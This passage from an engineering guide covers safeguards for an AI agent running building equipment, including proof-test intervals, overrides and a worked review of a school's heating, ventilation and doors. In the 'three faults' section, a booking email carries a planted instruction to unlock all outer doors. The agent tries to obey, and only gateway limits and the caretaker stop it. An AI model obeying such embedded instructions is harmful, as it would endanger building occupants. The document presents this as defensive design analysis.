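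Before the fourth stage, engineers can sort the commands the agent could send into three groups. The first group contains commands that are easy to undo, such as a small change to a radiator valve, and the agent may repeat these. Commands in the second group do no harm once but cause wear or damage if repeated. For example, each start of a chiller's compressor heats the motor. If the manufacturer allows four starts an hour, the local controller should enforce at least 15 minutes between starts, however often the agent requests one. The agent should have no access to the third group, which includes replacing a controller's software, draining a heating system in winter and releasing a fire-suppression gas.

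Retries of failed commands also need a limit. If a valve hasn't moved after two attempts, the local controller can block a third and call a technician. Otherwise, the agent might raise the pump pressure to force the valve to move, and burst a pipe.

Trial and error belongs in the simulator, but only if the simulator models damage to the equipment. If a simulated compressor could start a hundred times an hour without damage, the agent, or the engineers tuning it, would learn that rapid restarts are a good way to hold a steady temperature.

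### When the model changes

A new version of the model is a new controller, even if the product's name and screens stay the same. It may be better on average and still do worse in the one situation that matters to this building. Other changes can also invalidate part of the earlier testing:

| Change | Stage where testing restarts |
|---|---|
| New model version, or new instructions for the agent | Simulation |
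| New commands or wider permissions | Simulation, then the workbench controllers |
| New software in a controller, gateway or connected office computer | Workbench controllers |
| A moved or replaced sensor | Advice only, for equipment that relies on it |
| A new use for a room, such as a store that becomes a nursery | Advice only, for that room |

Retesting after a change can be much quicker than the first round if the engineers have kept their test cases. They can give the old and new versions the same 3,000 recorded situations and look only at the differences. If the two versions disagree on 90 of them by more than the usual variation between runs, someone can read all 90 in a day or so. Comparing average scores would hide these cases.

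The owner needs to know when the agent changes. The contract should lock the agent to a specific model version, require notice before any replacement, and forbid the supplier from switching to another model when its servers are busy. As a check, the agent can respond to the same 20 stored situations every night without access to the equipment. If its responses move well outside their earlier range, a fixed program returns the equipment to fallback control until someone finds out why.

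Suppliers eventually retire old versions, sometimes before a customer has finished testing the new one. The building then has to run on conventional control until testing is finished. If the supplier changes models every month and the tests take six weeks, the agent will never be ready, so the buyer should check for this before signing.

### How often to test overrides and shutdowns

A shutdown device can fail years before anyone needs it, without any visible sign. Engineers look for such hidden failures with proof tests, which make the device do its job under controlled conditions. Just after a successful test, the chance that the device has failed is close to zero. It then grows until the next test, so on average:

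chance of failure when needed ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

Suppose the separate cut-off on a swimming pool's chlorine pump fails unnoticed once in 20 years on average, a rate of 0.05 a year.

| Time between tests | Average chance that the cut-off fails when needed |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.002, or 1 in 480 |
| One year | 0.025, or 1 in 40 |
| Five years | 0.125, or 1 in 8 |

The formula slightly overstates the risk at long intervals, but doubling the interval still roughly doubles the chance of failure. An owner who wants that chance to be no more than 1 in 100 can solve for the interval, which is 2 × 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4 years, or about five months.

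The right test interval also depends on how often the agent brings the chlorine to the cut-off level. If this previously happened once every five years, yearly tests would leave 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005 unstopped overdoses a year, or one in 200 years. If a new agent makes it happen every two years, the rate rises to one in 80 years. Testing about every five months would return the rate to about one in 200 years, though correcting the agent would be better.

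This assumes that the test finds every fault, and real tests don't. The two banks in Singapore had rehearsed the move to their backup data centres every year without discovering the problems that delayed them. Suppose a yearly test of the pool's cut-off finds only 80% of possible faults, because the technician presses a test button and never exposes the sensor to chlorine. The other 20% can build up until someone replaces the device after ten years:

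0.8 × 0.05 × 1 ÷ 2 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07

That is nearly three times the figure in the table. Pressing the button every month would reduce it only to about 0.05. Putting the sensor in a bucket of water with too much chlorine once a year and checking that the pump stops would help more. The technician should also check the sensor's position, since the probes at Taum Sauk worked but were at the wrong height.

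The same formula applies to manual overrides, but many take only a minute to test. Every month, staff can turn the switch that disconnects the agent and confirm that the fallback takes over and the agent's commands no longer arrive. Testing an emergency stop may have to wait for a quieter period, because a sudden stop puts stress on some machines. Any work on an override or shutdown calls for another test before the agent resumes control, even if the next scheduled test isn't due.

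When two devices protect the same equipment, different people should test them on different days. Otherwise, a technician who misunderstands how to reset one would leave both disabled. The contractor's staff at Buncefield made this kind of mistake when they left off the padlock.

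## A worked review: an AI agent running a school's heating, ventilation and doors

The school in this example and all its figures are invented for illustration. It is a Friday evening in January, −15 °C outside and 18 °C inside. A basketball club has the hall until 22:00, and after that nobody is due until Monday at 7:00. The school has two gas boilers, four air handlers and six electrically locked outer doors. An AI agent in a distant data centre sends commands through a gateway to the local controllers. The supplier wants the agent to run the building all weekend, and the head teacher has to decide whether to allow that.

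### One row for each actuator

The fire alarm and the protection systems outrank everyone in the priority column, and the agent can't change anything in the shutdown column.

| Actuator | What the agent may command | Limits | Failure state | Independent shutdown | Manual override | Priority, highest first | Time to harm (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Water temperature | 40–70 °C; one boiler always enabled from October to April | No power: gas valve closes. No commands: own controls hold 60 °C | Cut-out with its own sensor stops the gas at 95 °C | Switch on the boiler panel | Caretaker, agent | Minutes if they overheat, 20 hours if they stop |
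| Radiator valves | Room temperature | 12–22 °C | No power: spring open. No commands: room controller holds 12 °C | Boiler cut-out | Knob on the valve | Person in the room, caretaker, agent | 20 hours |
| Air-handler fans | On, off, speed | Supply and exhaust fans run only together | No power: stop. No commands: fixed timetable | Freeze thermostat cuts their power | Hand-off-auto switch, with the thermostat active in "hand" | Caretaker, agent | 40 seconds if the coil has no hot water |
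| Outdoor-air dampers | Share of outdoor air | Closed unless the fan is running | Spring closed | Freeze thermostat cuts their power | Crank | Caretaker, agent | 40 seconds |
| Heating-coil valves | Only the target air temperature, 16–20 °C | Local controller positions the valve | Spring open | Freeze thermostat cuts their power | Handwheel | Caretaker, local controller | 40 seconds |
| Coil pumps | Nothing | Run whenever either outdoor sensor reads below 5 °C | No power: stop. No commands: run | Motor overload switch | Hand-off-auto switch | Caretaker, local controller | 40 seconds if the fan is running |
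| Outer-door locks | A request to unlock one named door | Caretaker confirms; the door relocks on its own timer | Locked from outside, open from inside | Push bar pulls the latch back mechanically | Key | Person leaving, caretaker, agent | Seconds in a fire |

Several rows are there because of earlier failures. The coil pumps don't depend on a single outdoor sensor, and the fans run in pairs, because one drifting sensor stopped the pumps and then the supply fans in the university laboratory. The agent can ask for only one door because 48 cell doors opened together in Miami. The doors have ordinary keys because a faulty update disabled hundreds of LockState locks. The radiators have knobs because staff at Minnechaug had no switch for their lights.

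### Twenty hours for the building

If both boilers stop, the building cools quickly at first and then more slowly, as the difference between indoors and outdoors shrinks:

indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + starting difference × e^(−hours ÷ time constant)

The time constant is the number of hours in which the difference falls to about 37% of its starting value. It is long for a heavy, well-insulated building and short for a draughty one. This school's is 40 hours. The starting difference is 33 degrees, and at 5 °C indoors it would be 20, so:

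time to reach 5 °C = 40 × ln(33 ÷ 20) ≈ 20 hours

The limit is 5 °C rather than zero because the formula gives an average, and pipes in outside walls and roof spaces are colder than that. If nobody noticed a failure at 23:00 on Friday, the building would be about −7 °C when the staff arrived on Monday.

A person can prevent that if the alarm comes early enough. An alarm set at 14 °C sounds after 5.2 hours. Allowing half an hour to wake the caretaker and read the alarm, half an hour for the drive and an hour and a half to restart a boiler brings the total to 7.7 hours, which is within half the time to harm. An alarm set at 10 °C would sound only after 11.1 hours, and the response would miss that limit before the caretaker could set out.

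The 40-hour time constant also assumes that the fans are off. Suppose the building loses 5 kilowatts for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and each air handler would add 2.8 kilowatts per degree if it blew in unheated outdoor air. With all four running, the time constant drops to about 12 hours and the school cools to 5 °C in about six. The reviewer should also repeat the calculation for the coldest credible night. At −25 °C outside with the fans off, the school would reach 5 °C in 14 hours instead of 20.

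### Forty seconds for a heating coil

Each air handler has a heating coil that warms outdoor air before it mixes with air from the rooms. How long the coil takes to freeze depends on the coil itself, the airflow and the water temperature, so the reviewer has to calculate the time for the actual equipment or get it from the manufacturer.

Suppose the coil holds 10 kilograms of water at 40 °C. Its pump stops while the fan keeps blowing air at −15 °C over it, and the air removes 1.4 kilowatts for each degree between water and air. Cooling a kilogram of water by one degree means removing 4.2 kilojoules, so this coil has a time constant of 10 × 4.2 ÷ 1.4 = 30 seconds. The difference has to fall from 55 degrees to 15 before ice can form:

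time to reach 0 °C = 30 × ln(55 ÷ 15) ≈ 39 seconds

Freezing the water means removing another 334 kilojoules per kilogram, which takes about 159 seconds at the rate the air is then removing heat. In total, the water in the coil would freeze solid in a little over three minutes. A tube could burst sooner, because water trapped between two plugs of ice cannot escape. The coil's metal slows the freezing slightly, but the most exposed tubes freeze before the rest.

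Thirty-nine seconds is too short for someone to drive to the school, or for a valve that takes 90 seconds to open. The quickest remedy is to stop the cold air. A freeze thermostat with its sensing tube stretched across the coil can do that through its own wiring, without the agent, the network or the local controller. If it trips when the air leaving the coil falls to 4 °C, and the coil warms the air halfway to the water's temperature, it will trip after about 11 seconds, when the water is still at 23 °C. An installer can measure whether the thermostat reacts, the fan slows down and the damper springs shut within the remaining 28 seconds.

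### Three faults on the same night

At 20:00 one outdoor sensor begins to drift, and by 21:00 it reads 18 °C. The agent concludes that the evening is mild, lowers the boiler water to 40 °C and lets more outdoor air into the hall. The coil pumps keep running because the other sensor still reads −15 °C and the local controller acts on the colder reading. Once the readings have differed by more than 3 °C for ten minutes, the caretaker gets an alarm and the controller rejects any command from the agent that depends on the outdoor temperature. If both sensors were wrong, for example because someone had mounted them above the same kitchen exhaust, the pumps would stop and the freeze thermostat would then stop the fan. The coil would survive, but the hall would be stuffy for the players' last hour.

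The second fault is a lost connection to the data centre, also at 21:00. The agent's setpoint for the hall expires when the club leaves at 22:00, and the local controller then holds 12 °C. The boilers follow their own controls, and the hall door relocks on its own timer. A dialler with a battery and a mobile connection alerts the caretaker that the agent is offline, and nobody needs to drive in. But a storm that cuts the connection may also cut the power. The boilers would then stop, the 20 hours would begin, and the caretaker could no longer fix the problem by restarting a boiler. The caretaker needs a written plan for that case, such as connecting a generator or draining the pipes.

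The third fault comes from a booking email. The sender asks an ordinary question about the hall and, below it, gives an instruction to unlock all the outer doors at 23:00 for a delivery. The agent tries to obey. The gateway has no command for unlocking all the doors, and it rejects six separate requests because only one door may be unlocked at a time. One request does reach the caretaker's phone, as "Unlock hall door, Friday 23:00–23:30, no booking at this time", and the caretaker refuses it.

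A more patient attacker would book the hall properly for a plausible hour. The caretaker would probably approve, and the attacker could then enter like any other hirer. The inner door between the hall and the classrooms therefore needs an ordinary lock that the agent can't operate. If the attacker had instead planted an instruction to turn off the heating, the 12 °C limit would have stopped it without anyone having to notice.

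### A design that passes on paper

Now suppose the supplier offers to leave out the four freeze thermostats, because the local controllers already contain a frost protection program. The program opens the coil valve, runs the pump and stops the fan if the coil gets too cold. To avoid false alarms in summer, it is active only when the main outdoor sensor reads below 5 °C. The reviewer goes through a form, and every answer is true:

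| Question on the form | Supplier's answer | With the outdoor sensor stuck at 18 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Do the coils have frost protection? | Yes | The program is inactive |
| Does it work without the agent? | Yes | It is inactive with or without the agent |
| Does it work without the internet? | Yes | The false reading comes from inside the school |
| Can it stop the fan by itself? | Yes | It never gives the command |

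The first fault defeats this design completely, because the same false reading that makes the agent request more outdoor air also switches off the protection against it. Similarly, one abandoned main gave both gas regulators in the Merrimack Valley false readings. The form needed a question about which sensors the protection shares with the agent, instead of one about whether the protection was separate.

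A ten-minute test would have found the problem. On a mild day, a technician runs an air handler and chills the coil's temperature sensor with freezing spray. A hard-wired thermostat would stop the fan, but the supplier's program leaves it running because the program is inactive in mild weather.

### Which rules bind the school

Suppose the school is in the European Union. Most duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people can monitor these systems, disregard or reverse their output, and halt them in a safe state using a stop button or similar procedure. The supplier must build in these measures where technically feasible, or specify measures for the user to put in place.

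In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty, partly because the technical standards were late. It now begins on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. High-risk systems that are on the market before then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that could matter to a state school.

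The agent in the table is probably not high-risk. The list of sensitive uses includes the supply of heating, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit this to district heating and cooling companies that a government has identified as critical. The education entries cover admissions, grading, choosing a pupil's level and watching for cheating in tests, so they don't cover running a school's boilers either.

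The other way for an AI system to be high-risk is to be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a gas appliance. Under the July amendment, AI used solely for efficiency, automation or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example from household heating. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component if its failure would only cause discomfort or higher bills. Software that tunes the gas combustion may be one if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. The school's legal position and its engineering are therefore both simpler if the agent doesn't control the burner.

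The legal definition doesn't specify whether a separate cut-out counts when deciding if a failure would endanger anyone. The Commission's combustion example depends on how the product is designed, and its chapter on critical infrastructure says assessors should consider backup systems, which suggests that a cut-out helps. But the guidelines are a draft from May, two months before the amendment. The school should ask the supplier for its classification in writing, with reasons.

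The AI Act already requires the school to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, however the agent is classified. The school doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. It could sensibly start by training the caretaker on the agent's limits and on the switch that disconnects it.

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. An air handler appears to meet its definition of machinery because it has a motor and moving parts assembled for one purpose. The duties fall mainly on manufacturers, importers and distributors, but anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification, including a digital one, is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for extra protection, such as a new guard that requires changes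 to the safety controls.

Suppose a fan could previously start only from a switch beside it, but the agent can now start it while someone is cleaning inside. If the access door then needs a new sensor wired into the safety controls, the change may well qualify. The contract should state whether the school or the installer is responsible for the change.

The July amendment also means that Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among six categories that need assessment by an outside body. A freeze thermostat that is just a switch does not need this assessment.

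Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protection systems that must work on demand. Its main document on AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that sets no requirements. Among other arrangements, the report covers the one in the table, where conventional safety functions protect equipment that an AI system controls. Formal standards would carry more weight. They would still be voluntary, but a manufacturer who follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirements.

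The best-known security guide is from NIST, the US standards institute. Its current edition is *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). In its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST proposed expanding the guide's coverage of building automation and AI, and it has since written that it expected to share a draft later in 2026. NIST has also published a one-page set of first steps for building owners with few resources, which would suit a school better than the full guide. Like the NIST documents, the advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC against letting language models make safety decisions is only guidance.

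| Rule or guide | Date | Does it bind this school? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, staff understanding of AI | In force since February 2025, reworded in July 2026 | Yes |
| AI Act, human oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Only if the agent is high-risk, which is unlikely |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | Mainly the manufacturer, unless the school substantially modifies a machine |
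| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | No |
| NIST guide | Current edition September 2023; draft revision expected in late 2026 | No |

National fire and building rules bind the school as well, and they apply to the exit doors whether or not an agent is involved.

The head teacher can use the contract to get what Article 14 describes before 2028. It can require a working override and a stop that leaves the heating under local control, and it can let the school withhold the final payment until the supplier has demonstrated both on a cold day.
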